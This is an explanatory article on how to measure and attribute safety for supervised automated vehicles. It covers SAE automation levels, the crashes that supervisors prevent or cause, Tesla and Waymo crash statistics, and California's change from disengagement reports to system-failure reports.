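# Counting the crashes a human prevented: responsibility and safety records for supervised automated vehicles

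## What does a human supervisor do, and what is a counterfactual safety record?

Automated vehicles are cars, trucks and shuttles in which software does some or all of the driving. Many still have a supervisor, a person who monitors the vehicle and can take control or stop it. Supervision makes these vehicles safer, but it also makes the software's own safety hard to measure, because the crashes a supervisor prevents often don't appear in any public record. A counterfactual safety record lists the crashes that the vehicle would probably have had if nobody had stepped in.

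In an invented but ordinary example, an automated car is travelling along a city street where a delivery truck is stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on. The car does not slow. The supervisor gives the software a moment to react, then brakes hard. The car stops short of the truck, and there is no collision. The supervisor switches the automation back on and the trip continues.

When a supervisor brakes in time to prevent a crash, it is unclear how the company should record the event. It doesn't belong in a crash log, because there was no crash. It can go in a log of interventions, but the entry would look the same if the software had been about to brake and the supervisor had been quicker. It is also unclear who is responsible. The software may have failed at one of the most basic parts of driving, but nobody has an injury to sue over. Responsibility depends partly on who was supposed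 to be driving, which can differ between two cars that behave identically on the road.

### Who is meant to be driving

Most regulators and companies decide who is driving by using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere), and the important division here is between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, gives SAE's plain wording. Up to Level 2, "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel, and you must supervise constantly. From Level 3 upward, "you are not driving" while the feature is on, even if you sit in the driver's seat.

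Driver assistance here means Level 2, a system that steers and controls speed while the human remains the driver. An automated driving system means Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the whole driving task under set conditions. At Level 3, according to *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA, the system drives and the person must be available to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the person is only a passenger.

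In the case of the stopped truck, a human using driver assistance was supposed to notice the truck, so braking for it was ordinary driving. At Level 3, the car issued no takeover request, so the person who braked did more than the level requires. At Level 4, avoiding the truck was the system's job alone, and SAE International counts crash avoidance as part of what such a system does.

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE scale. It found a gap between the clarity the scale offers and what its audience understands, but also concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to find. Supervised testing adds another difficulty. The levels describe what engineers designed a feature to do, and a company testing a Level 4 system puts a person behind the wheel of a car designed to operate without one. Under California's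 testing rules, set out in the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the car is still an autonomous test vehicle when a human monitor is on board. The explanatory site Newly Possible, however, offers the rule of thumb in its *Driving Automation Definitions* that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. Read literally, that makes the test driver a driver. The site adds that "driving" may have a broader meaning in law, so an SAE level may not decide a lawsuit.

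### Four kinds of supervisor

A **test driver** sits in the driver's seat of a vehicle under development. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's 2026 rules, describes the job as watching the traffic around the vehicle, the response of the steering and brakes, and how the automated system handles what it encounters. The test driver must also be able to take over immediately.

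An **owner using driver assistance** has much the same view of the road and the same pedals, but is a customer and, by SAE's definition, the driver.

An **on-board safety monitor** rides in a vehicle that carries passengers, sometimes without a steering wheel in reach. Tesla has used two arrangements at once. In January 2026, Klender reported in *Tesla launches public Robotaxi rides in Austin with no Safety Monitor* that monitors in Austin sat in the passenger seat, while those in the San Francisco Bay Area sat in the driver's seat and used Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance product that Tesla sells to owners. A Bay Area monitor was therefore roughly a taxi driver using advanced driver assistance. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August 2026 the Austin cars appeared to be running with no monitor on board.

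A **remote operator** works at a screen away from the vehicle, in one of two roles. A remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle over a data link. A remote assistant gives the system information or advice while the system keeps driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven US companies in early 2026, found that most remote staff only advise, though Tesla allows its operators to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that its specialists respond when a truck requests help but cannot operate the truck themselves.

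A remote assistant could hardly have kept the car from hitting the stopped truck. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). An agent cannot continuously watch more than 40 cars, and a car that has not detected the truck would not request help with it. Remote assistants can still affect safety by giving bad advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. But remote assistants rarely prevent crashes the way a person with a brake pedal does, and most of the evidence on prevented crashes concerns people inside the vehicle.

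### Sorting what happens

An intervention is any act by which the supervisor overrides or stops the system. A disengagement occurs when the human or the system switches off automated driving. The two overlap but are not the same. A test driver who takes the wheel to park at the depot disengages the system without preventing a crash, and a system that shuts itself off after a sensor fault disengages without any human act.

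Published definitions of disengagement differ as well. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020), a paper by Waymo staff, counts every switch-off for any reason and describes California's reporting definition as narrower, limited to certain safety-relevant cases. The California DMV, explaining why it has since dropped disengagement reports, says the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Because a regulator and a company under its rules read the same term so differently, comparisons of disengagement counts between companies deserve little weight.

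A near miss is an event that almost became a crash, whoever or whatever prevented it. In some near misses, the supervisor plays no part in preventing the crash, because the system swerves or a cyclist jumps out of the way. A supervisor who brakes early and gently may also prevent a crash without anything that looks like a near miss.

Calling the stopped-truck event a prevented crash is a counterfactual claim, a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different. In this case, the claim is that there would have been a crash if the supervisor had not braked. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the supervisor intervened and whether a crash would have happened without intervention.

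| | The supervisor intervened | The supervisor did not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **The system would have crashed** | Prevented crash | Missed crash |
| **The system would not have crashed** | Needless intervention | Uneventful driving |

In the right-hand column, the supervisor does nothing, so what the system would have done is what it did, and any crash can be observed. In the left-hand column, the human's action has replaced the system's, so a prevented crash and a needless intervention can look the same from the roadside. Telling them apart requires reconstructing what would have happened without the intervention, usually by computer simulation. A collision in such a simulation is called a predicted contact.

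The table also gives supervisor effectiveness, the share of the system's would-be crashes that the supervisor prevents. It equals the number of prevented crashes divided by the total number of prevented and missed crashes.

An intervention can be judged needless only in hindsight, so the word is not a criticism of the supervisor, who has to act before knowing whether a crash would happen. Needless interventions probably outnumber prevented crashes by a wide margin, though the best-known figure overstates that margin. Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have followed Waymo's disengagements and found no contact in more than 99.9% of them. They also note that only a tiny fraction of disengagements were related to safety, so most of that 99.9% were never attempts to prevent a crash.

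Two kinds of event don't fit the table well. In one, the intervention only makes a crash less severe. For example, the supervisor brakes late and the car bumps the truck at walking pace instead of hitting it at full speed. The system would have crashed and the human intervened, but there was still a collision. Schwall and colleagues found two real contacts of this kind, and both would have been moderately worse if the operator had left the system in control. They recorded both under the worse, simulated outcome, which is the right choice for judging the system.

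In the other, the intervention causes the crash. In October 2018 a Waymo car was driving itself at about 21 miles per hour through Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to move into its lane. The test driver took control and steered right, into the path of a motorcycle that had just pulled out to overtake, and the rider was injured. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reported that in simulation the system would have slowed, shifted slightly within its lane and hit nobody. Waymo stood to benefit from that result, and its post describes the simulated manoeuvre without giving the data behind it. Still, the claim is plausible because the test driver had not seen the motorcycle, while Waymo says the system was tracking it.

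Remote drivers have caused crashes too. Electrek (2026) reports that in July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi would not move forward, and its on-board monitor asked for support. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. The counterfactual needs no simulation in this case, because the car was not moving forward and would not have hit the fence if the operator had left it alone.

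### Three records of the same driving

A company that runs supervised vehicles could publish any of three records: the crashes that happened, the interventions, or the crashes predicted without the supervisor, which is the counterfactual record. The stopped truck adds nothing to the crash record, one entry to the intervention record and, if a simulation ends in a collision, one entry to the counterfactual record. The Mountain View collision adds one entry each to the crash and intervention records and, if Waymo's simulation is right, none to the counterfactual record.

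Waymo's figures for metropolitan Phoenix show the size of the gap. They cover 6.1 million miles with trained operators in 2019 and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Schwall and colleagues list 20 contacts that happened, including ones as minor as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car. Their simulations add 27 contacts that operators prevented. Including the two contacts that operators softened, the system was predicted to hit something or be hit after 29 disengagements if left alone. The paper doesn't give the total number of disengagements, but if those 29 are less than 0.1% of them, there were more than 29,000, or at least one about every 210 miles.

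So the same fleet has a record of 20, 29 or more than 29,000, depending on what one counts. The 20 are a supervised record because they reflect the human and the system together; only one occurred with nobody at the wheel. The 29,000 mostly reflect the routine work of a test fleet. The 29 come closest to describing the system's own failures to avoid contact, though another driver made the first mistake in many of them, and all of them rest on simulations that the paper calls "informative, but not definitive". A full account of how the system would have fared alone also needs the contacts that operators did not avert, so the paper adds these to the 29 and reports 47 events.

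Few companies offer anything like this. All seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned about remote assistance declined to say even how often their remote staff step in.

### How good is the system, and who answers for it?

Arguments about prevented crashes often confuse two questions, even though a good answer to one can be a bad answer to the other. The first is how well the system drives, which is a matter of measurement. The second is who must answer for a given event to a court, a regulator or an employer, which is a matter of responsibility.

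In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Koopman and the lawyer Widen imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but in which every remaining death comes from an automated vehicle rolling through a stop sign. The fleet's average is excellent, but it would be no defence for the vehicle in any one of those deaths. Negligence means taking less care than a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances, and a prudent driver stops at stop signs.

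With a supervisor on board, the questions of measurement and responsibility depend on different facts even when nobody is hurt. Suppose a careful simulation shows that the car would have hit the stopped truck. That is evidence about how well the system drives, whoever was in the driver's seat, but responsibility depends heavily on who the supervisor was. If the supervisor was an owner using driver assistance, the person whose job it was to see the truck saw it and braked, and the maker can say it never promised that the product would do so itself. If the supervisor was a test driver in a Level 4 prototype, the system failed at the task its designers built it for, and an employee prevented the crash.

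Both answers are reversed in the Mountain View collision. According to Waymo, the system had the situation under control, so a measurement of the system alone should not count the collision against it. But a Waymo car with a Waymo test driver at the wheel still injured a motorcyclist. The official collision report, filed by Waymo (2018), has the box for "Conventional Mode" ticked. That shows who was steering at the moment of impact, but not whether the test driver, the company that trained him or the motorist who cut across should be held responsible for the injury.

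## Why does a supervised fleet's crash count not measure the system alone?

A crash that a supervised vehicle causes usually takes two failures. The system gets into trouble, and the supervisor doesn't get it out again. The crash count therefore depends on both of them:

observed crash rate = system's would-be crash rate × (1 − supervisor effectiveness) + rate of crashes caused by interventions

The would-be rate is how often the system would crash if nobody stepped in. Multiplying it by one minus supervisor effectiveness gives the rate of crashes the supervisor fails to prevent. The last term covers cases such as the Mountain View motorcycle collision, if Waymo's account is right.

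Suppose a system would crash once every 10,000 miles without intervention, and its supervisors prevent 98% of those crashes. The fleet then records one crash per 500,000 miles, leaving aside any that the supervisors cause. Engineers later improve the system so that it would crash only once every 100,000 miles without intervention. The supervisors now have much less to do, so their attention slips and they prevent only 90% of the crashes. The fleet now records one crash per million miles, so its crash rate has only halved even though the system's own rate has fallen by 90%.

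| | System alone: one crash every | Supervisors prevent | Fleet's record: one crash every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10,000 miles | 98% | 500,000 miles |
| Ten times better | 100,000 miles | 90% | 1,000,000 miles |
| Ten times better | 100,000 miles | 80% | 500,000 miles |
| Ten times better | 100,000 miles | 70% | about 333,000 miles |

If the human supervisors' effectiveness falls to 80%, the fleet's crash count shows no improvement from the better software. At 70%, the count is higher than it was with the bad software.

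Working backwards from the record is harder still, because we have to infer three unknown numbers from one observed number. If we know that a fleet crashes once per 500,000 miles, and guess that its supervisors prevent 90% to 98% of the crashes the system would otherwise have, we can conclude only that the system alone would crash once every 10,000 to 50,000 miles. That fivefold range matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to remove the supervisors.

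A supervisor's effectiveness also depends on the type of crash. A supervisor can do a lot to keep the car from hitting a stopped truck it is slowly approaching, but almost nothing to prevent another driver from rear-ending it at a red light. Waymo's Phoenix figures imply that operators prevented 27 of 47 contacts, a little under 60%. The share would probably be higher for crashes the system was about to cause.

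### Tesla's figures for owners

Owners supervise Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Tesla publishes a safety report on FSD and updates it each quarter with a rolling twelve months of North American driving. *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, an article in the French Tesla owners' magazine Tesla Mag, copied the figures from Tesla's site on October 27, 2026. Over the twelve months, cars with FSD on covered 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions.

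| | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Tesla driven by hand, without them (built before 2014) | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| US average (estimate) | 660,164 | 225,322 (estimate) |

Tesla's headline claim is that cars on FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than the US average. The factor is three compared with manually driven Teslas that have the same active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings.

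The gap has widened during 2026. In February, according to Teslarati (2026), Tesla reported one major collision per 5,300,676 miles on FSD and one per 2,175,763 by hand, a factor of 2.4. These two sets of figures contradict the claim in Motorhead (2026), *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, that even Tesla's own reports show a decline. The same newsletter reports that city driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 one, so the record improved while the miles got harder. Better software is the most likely reason, but under the formula, more careful owners could also explain the improvement.

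Tesla takes its threshold for a collision from a federal rule. An impact counts if it fires an airbag or changes the car's speed by at least 8 kilometers per hour (about 5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. A collision is major if an airbag or another one-use restraint fires, and minor otherwise. Anything below the threshold, such as a scraped mirror, doesn't count. Tesla includes every collision regardless of fault, which is good practice because the company doesn't have to judge its own product.

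### Five seconds

A supervised record also needs a rule for crashes that happen just after the supervisor takes over. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any moment in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver was steering by then. aggregoctt's *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, a reposted news story, quotes the company's reason, which is to include cases where the driver switches the system off or it "aborts on its own shortly before impact". Without such a rule, a company could blame the human for almost any crash the human tried to prevent.

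In the earlier example, a car is heading for a stopped delivery truck. If the supervisor brakes two seconds before impact and still hits the truck hard enough to count, Tesla rightly attributes the collision to FSD. If the supervisor brakes in time, there is no collision to record. The count therefore omits the crashes that supervisors prevent. A longer window would not add them, because any window is measured back from an impact and these cases have no impact.

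A longer window would catch crashes that happen several seconds after a takeover. For example, FSD might leave a car stranded across an oncoming lane, and the driver might take over but be hit by another car eight seconds later while still trying to get clear. Tesla's rule leaves that collision out of the FSD count. It presumably goes into the hand-driven count instead, where it raises the baseline crash rate and makes FSD look better by comparison.

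The federal crash-reporting order uses a 30-second window instead of a five-second one. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) objects to the shorter window because drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. That objection applies only when FSD has already switched itself off. If FSD stays on while the driver is slow to react, it is still on when the driver acts, and the collision will usually fall inside the window. A 30-second window has the opposite fault, since it would attribute to FSD a crash that a driver caused while driving manually half a minute after turning it off. Tesla could show how much the choice matters by publishing both counts.

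Tesla has begun shipping Automatic Collision Evasion, which can turn FSD on when a frontal collision is imminent or the driver seems distracted, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026). This complicates the five-second rule because in these cases the software supervises the human. If FSD fails to prevent the crash, a literal reading of the rule would count the human's mistake against FSD. If it succeeds, the safety record for manual driving improves because the software prevented a crash.

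### What the owners' figures compare

Most of Koopman's other objections concern the US average. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that every new car has, so a new Tesla should do better than that average with or without FSD. Tesla also defines crashes differently for the two groups. It counts its own major collisions by whether an airbag fired, but its national figure counts crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed, and many cars are towed without an airbag having fired. In a June letter to the federal regulator, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) pointed out that Tesla could have used an existing federal category for airbag crashes.

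Tesla says the towed-vehicle data are the closest federal match for its major collisions, because the main alternative mostly covers crashes that caused only property damage. It also concedes that the national estimate may be too high or too low. The estimate for minor collisions is especially weak because Tesla doesn't measure them separately, but assumes that the national ratio of minor to major collisions is the same as among hand-driven Teslas.

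Tesla relies mainly on the comparison with its own hand-driven cars, which have the same sensors and reporting system. This comparison is better and answers the objections about old cars and towed cars, but it also reduces the advantage from ninefold to threefold. Koopman made the same comparison with the November 2025 figures and found a 1.8-fold advantage, apparently from highway driving alone.

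Some objections still apply after the change of baseline. Koopman notes that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, and that he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. That would affect both kinds of driving, so it distorts the ratio only if such crashes are more common in one of them. The more serious problem is that drivers choose when to use FSD. If they turn it on for easy stretches and drive the difficult ones themselves, FSD will look safer even if it doesn't improve safety. Koopman gives the example of sun glare, which reportedly makes the system switch off and also puts human drivers at more risk.

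*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) shows how large this effect can be. It examined Tesla's reports from 2018 to 2021 on Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance product. Autopilot appeared to have a crash rate 43% lower than manual driving with active safety features. But 93% of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, compared with 30% of manually driven miles, and in national data cars crashed about twice as often per mile off the freeway as on it. The difference in roads alone would make Autopilot's crash rate about 37% lower. After Goodall adjusted for it, Autopilot's advantage shrank to 10%.

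Tesla now separates its results by type of road. Its *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, compares FSD with hand-driven Teslas in North America in 2025 and reports 40% fewer major collisions on local streets and 69% fewer on arterial roads. So the advantage does not come only from highways, and Goodall's adjustment would not eliminate it. But Tesla says, with much more caution than in its publicity, that it cannot control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that readers should treat the results as associations, not causal estimates.

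Even a perfectly matched comparison would be between a person with FSD and a person with emergency braking. Tesla itself lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for its low collision rates, and it calls judging the product on its maneuvers alone a "fundamental mischaracterization". This is fair for a product sold as supervised, because an owner deciding whether to turn FSD on wants to know how owner and software do together. But the same figures are misleading when someone offers them as evidence that the car could drive itself.

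FSD under supervision has one major collision per 6 million miles, and a hand-driven Tesla has one per 2 million. If owners prevent two-thirds of FSD's would-be major collisions, the software alone would do about as well as a person driving a Tesla by hand. If they prevent 90%, it would have a major collision every 600,000 miles, slightly worse than Tesla's estimate for the average American vehicle. Both calculations ignore crashes that owners cause by intervening, and accounting for those would make the software look somewhat better. Tesla's report doesn't say what share of collisions owners prevent, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

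### The European figures

FSD became legal in the Netherlands in April 2026 and in Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium over the next two months. *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU* (Thai, 2026) gives Tesla's first results, which run to July 26. FSD had 6 collisions in about 65 million kilometers, and Tesla claimed this was 5.2 times fewer than with manual driving. All six occurred off the highway, but Tesla still claimed a factor of 8.5 for highways, which is roughly the result if one assumes a single highway collision.

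Four weeks later, the count had doubled. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by August 24, FSD had 12 collisions in 102 million kilometers, compared with 627 in 1,296 million kilometers of hand driving, and Tesla's factor had fallen to 4.1. The two sets of figures imply a factor of about 3 for the added weeks alone. With counts this small, a few collisions change the factor a lot, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean FSD got worse.

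The mix of roads also makes FSD look safer in this comparison. Highways made up 64% of its European distance but only 45% of the hand-driven distance. If FSD had crashed at the hand-driven rate on each type of road, it would have had about 40 collisions, so the factor matched for road type is 3.4. Given chance alone, that factor could be anywhere from about 2 to 6.5. The data point to fewer collisions under supervised FSD, but they can't support a precise multiple, and they don't include a count of the collisions that European owners prevented.

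Tesla also cites 793,000 miles that its engineering drivers covered on FSD in eight European countries with no collision caused by the system's performance. At the collision rate of manually driven Teslas in North America, that distance would produce about one minor collision and probably no major one. A poor system with a professional driver watching it would produce the same result as a good system.

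Regulators have been wary of such totals. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla sent the comparison with the US average to Swedish and Dutch authorities. The Dutch regulator, which approved FSD, says it does not rely on "marketing claims or external statistics" and runs its own tests.

### Robotaxis with a monitor aboard

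Tesla's robotaxis began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first always with a monitor. By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes there to the federal regulator, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). Several outlets used this count to calculate a crash rate. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14, got one crash per 57,000 miles, and concluded that the robotaxis crashed up to eight times as often as human drivers.

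That multiple deserves little weight. The news site Electrek extrapolated the mileage from Tesla's quarterly earnings data, as EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) explains. NHTSA can't supply a better number because, as it notes, companies don't have to report even how many vehicles they operate. The human benchmark of one crash per 500,000 miles covers crashes reported to the police, whereas Tesla has to report contacts far too minor for anyone to call the police. To allow for unreported human crashes, Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (2026) lowers the benchmark to one per 200,000 miles. On that basis, and without considering who hit whom, the robotaxis would have crashed three and a half times as often as human drivers instead of nearly nine.

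For almost a year nobody outside could ask, because Tesla had redacted every description. In May 2026 it released them. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* (2026) reprints Tesla's account of each one from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a monitor aboard. They fall into four groups:

- In eight, somebody else hit the Tesla, usually while it was standing still. A pedicab clipped its mirror at a red light, and a city bus sideswiped it.
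- In five, the system drove into something that wasn't moving: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a curb and the bed of a parked tow truck.
- In two, a remote operator was driving. One is the collision with a fence in July 2025. In the other, in January 2026, an operator drove a stopped car into a construction barricade at 9 mph.
- The remaining two involved a dog that ran into the road and a punctured tire.

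The groups match the terms of the formula quite closely. Supervisor effectiveness was probably near zero for the eight crashes in the first group, because a monitor in the passenger seat can't stop a truck from rolling into the back of the car. The next five are crashes the monitor missed. Four of them happened at 6 mph or less, and a person in that seat would have trouble judging the clearance at the far mirror or the rear bumper. The two with a remote operator belong to the last term, crashes caused by interventions. The crashes that the monitors prevented are missing, and they would be the best evidence of whether the cars were ready to run without monitors.

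Few of the 17 impacts can have changed the Tesla's speed by 5 mph in a fraction of a second, so most would not count even as minor collisions in the owners' report. Dividing the robotaxi rate by the FSD rate would therefore compare scrapes with serious impacts.

### After the monitors left

Tesla began running some Austin cars without a monitor on January 22, 2026. Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) still found only one such car when Tesla filed its February crash data. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the company claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and more than a million by September 3. By October 18 the total was 3.1 million, two-thirds of it in Austin and the rest in Dallas, Houston, Orlando, Tampa and Miami.

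That last figure comes from Tesla's new safety report for robotaxis, which Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarizes. Tesla reports that no robotaxi injured anyone, deployed an airbag, or hit a pedestrian or cyclist over the 3.1 million miles. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions, 4.1 airbag collisions and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist.

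The zeros are good news, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Tesla's injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. That rule is reasonable for judging the software, but it gives a misleading picture of who got hurt. At the rate in the owners' report, a hand-driven Tesla would be expected to have one or two collisions that set off an airbag in 3.1 million miles, and would have none about a fifth of the time. The robotaxis also stay off highways, where speeds are higher. Human drivers would be expected to hit an average of only 0.5 pedestrians or cyclists over that distance, so zero is the most likely result for them too.

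The federal crash reports give a fuller count of small events. Motorhead's tally of the data through September 2026 lists 43 robotaxi crashes, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. There were about three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. These counts are provisional. EVwire (2026) had reported no crashes for June, and according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), at least one August crash happened with a monitor aboard, so the split may not be exact. The median speed before impact across all 43 crashes was 1 mph, according to AutoGuide.

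Tesla's crash count rose in August and September, which Motorhead describes as a surge, but its mileage grew faster. Tesla had nine driverless crashes in the 380,000 miles to late July, or one per 42,000 miles. The next 15 came in roughly 1.6 million miles, or one per 107,000. The counts are small and only Tesla can check the mileage, so the safest conclusion is that the crash rate per mile did not rise.

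Over the whole period to September, the driverless cars had about one crash per 80,000 miles, compared with an estimated one per 57,000 with monitors. Under the formula, removing monitors from an unchanged system lowers the crash rate only if they had been causing more crashes than they prevented, and none of the 17 descriptions attributes a crash to a monitor. So something else must differ between the two periods. The software was newer, the cars were spreading to other cities, and the 57,000 figure is based on a guess about mileage.

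Even with no human in the car, remote operators can still affect the crash record. Motorhead finds five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January 22, and Tesla reported the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. In at least four, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. Tesla's robotaxi report includes crashes under remote control, so its zero counts apply to the whole service. But the automated system can get human help when it is stuck, so those counts don't quite measure the system alone.

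### Waymo with and without a driver

Waymo's insurance claims allow a similar comparison with better data. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023), a joint study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims, which seek payment from Waymo for injury or damage. In 3.8 million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles. Swiss Re's baselines for human drivers, adjusted for where the cars drove, were 1.11 and 3.26. Both kinds of claim were also well below the human baseline in more than 35 million miles of testing with a trained specialist at the wheel.

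The difference between the two Waymo records does not show how many crashes the specialists prevented. The numbers are too small, since 0.78 claims per million miles over 3.8 million miles is three claims. More data would not remove the larger problem, which is that the two fleets were doing different jobs. A company takes the driver out only where it already trusts the software, and keeps one in the car for new neighborhoods and untried maneuvers. The testing miles also go back further, so they include older software. Harder driving and worse software would each add crashes to the supervised fleet's record, and either could hide a large number of prevented crashes. If the specialists prevented nine crashes in ten, but their cars would otherwise have crashed ten times as often as the driverless ones, the two records would look the same.

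A fairer test would run the same version of the software on the same streets in the same months, and randomly assign supervisors to some of the cars. Companies could do this while they phase supervisors out, when both kinds of car are on the road. The test would still need millions of miles to record a useful number of serious crashes, and it would expose the public to any crashes that supervisors would have prevented.

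## What do official records count when a human prevents a crash?

Companies' crash figures leave out the crashes that supervisors prevent, so government records are the obvious place to look for them. The United States has two main sets: reports that California collects from companies testing automated vehicles on its roads, and crash reports that the federal regulator, NHTSA, collects nationwide. For about ten years, California's reports came closer than any other official American record to counting prevented crashes, but in 2026 the state replaced them with narrower ones.

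### California's disengagement reports

Under the old rule, every company with a California testing permit had to file a report by January 1, covering the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, said whether the vehicle had a driver, described in plain language what had happened, and said whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. The company also listed the miles each vehicle had driven each month, so anyone could work out the number of disengagements per mile.

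The report had no field for how close the vehicle came to hitting something, or whether it would have crashed without intervention. In the example with the delivery truck stopped in the car's lane, the entry might record that a test driver on a city street took over because the car did not slow for a stopped truck. A reader couldn't tell whether the car was ten or 100 feet from the truck at the time.

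Waymo's staff and the California DMV disagree about whether companies had to report routine deactivations. The regulation's text supports Waymo's view that they did not. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, required a company to report a deactivation only if it detected "a failure of the autonomous technology", or if safe operation required the test driver to switch the system off and take "immediate manual control". A company did not have to report a test driver switching off the automation to park at the depot.

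The DMV may have been describing what companies sent in, since the second trigger gave them a lot of discretion over which takeovers to report. Suppose two companies run identical cars, and the test drivers at each take over 100 times in 10,000 miles because they don't like what the car is doing. The first company reports all 100, reasoning that a professional driver felt unsafe each time. The second replays every takeover in simulation, decides that the car would have coped in 95 cases, and reports the other five. The first company appears to go 100 miles between disengagements and the second 2,000, though their cars drive equally well. The rule didn't settle which company was right. Google, whose car project became Waymo, was already using simulation to sort its takeovers in its 2015 report.

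Differences in routes made companies even harder to compare. A company testing in downtown San Francisco will need more takeovers than one testing in a quiet suburb. The reports gave the type of road for disengagements but not for miles driven, so nobody outside the company could calculate a disengagement rate for city streets alone.

The reports also left out most supervised driving:

- They covered Levels 3 to 5, so they had no entries from owners using driver assistance, who do far more supervising than test drivers do.
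- They covered testing, so a company's commercial driverless service did not appear in them.
- They covered California's public roads, so the Phoenix miles behind Waymo's count of prevented contacts were never in them.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used the reports to argue that the cars still needed human drivers. The reports were reasonable evidence for that claim, because a company that reports its test drivers taking over for safety is admitting that the software, at least the version under test, needed them. They were much weaker evidence about which company was ahead.

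### From disengagements to system failures

California adopted its new rules on April 28, 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The first draft, a year earlier, had kept disengagement reporting. The DMV then took written comments and held a hearing in San Francisco, and by December 2025 it had decided to drop the requirement. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* credits commenters who wanted companies to report system failures instead of large numbers of routine disengagements.

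The replacement is called a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is SAE's term for the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road, but not choosing a destination. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the failure as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that keeps the system "from reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis". The definition includes "degraded or inhibited" system performance. A company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to such a failure.

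Some of the changes are clear improvements. Companies now report monthly instead of yearly, and they give the time of each event and its coordinates to within about 10 meters. The DMV can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a reported failure, including the distance to objects in the vehicle's path and the braking commands the system issued. That is much of what an engineer would need to work out whether the car was going to stop. These duties began 120 days after the rules took effect, which is late August 2026 if the 120 days are counted from the day of adoption.

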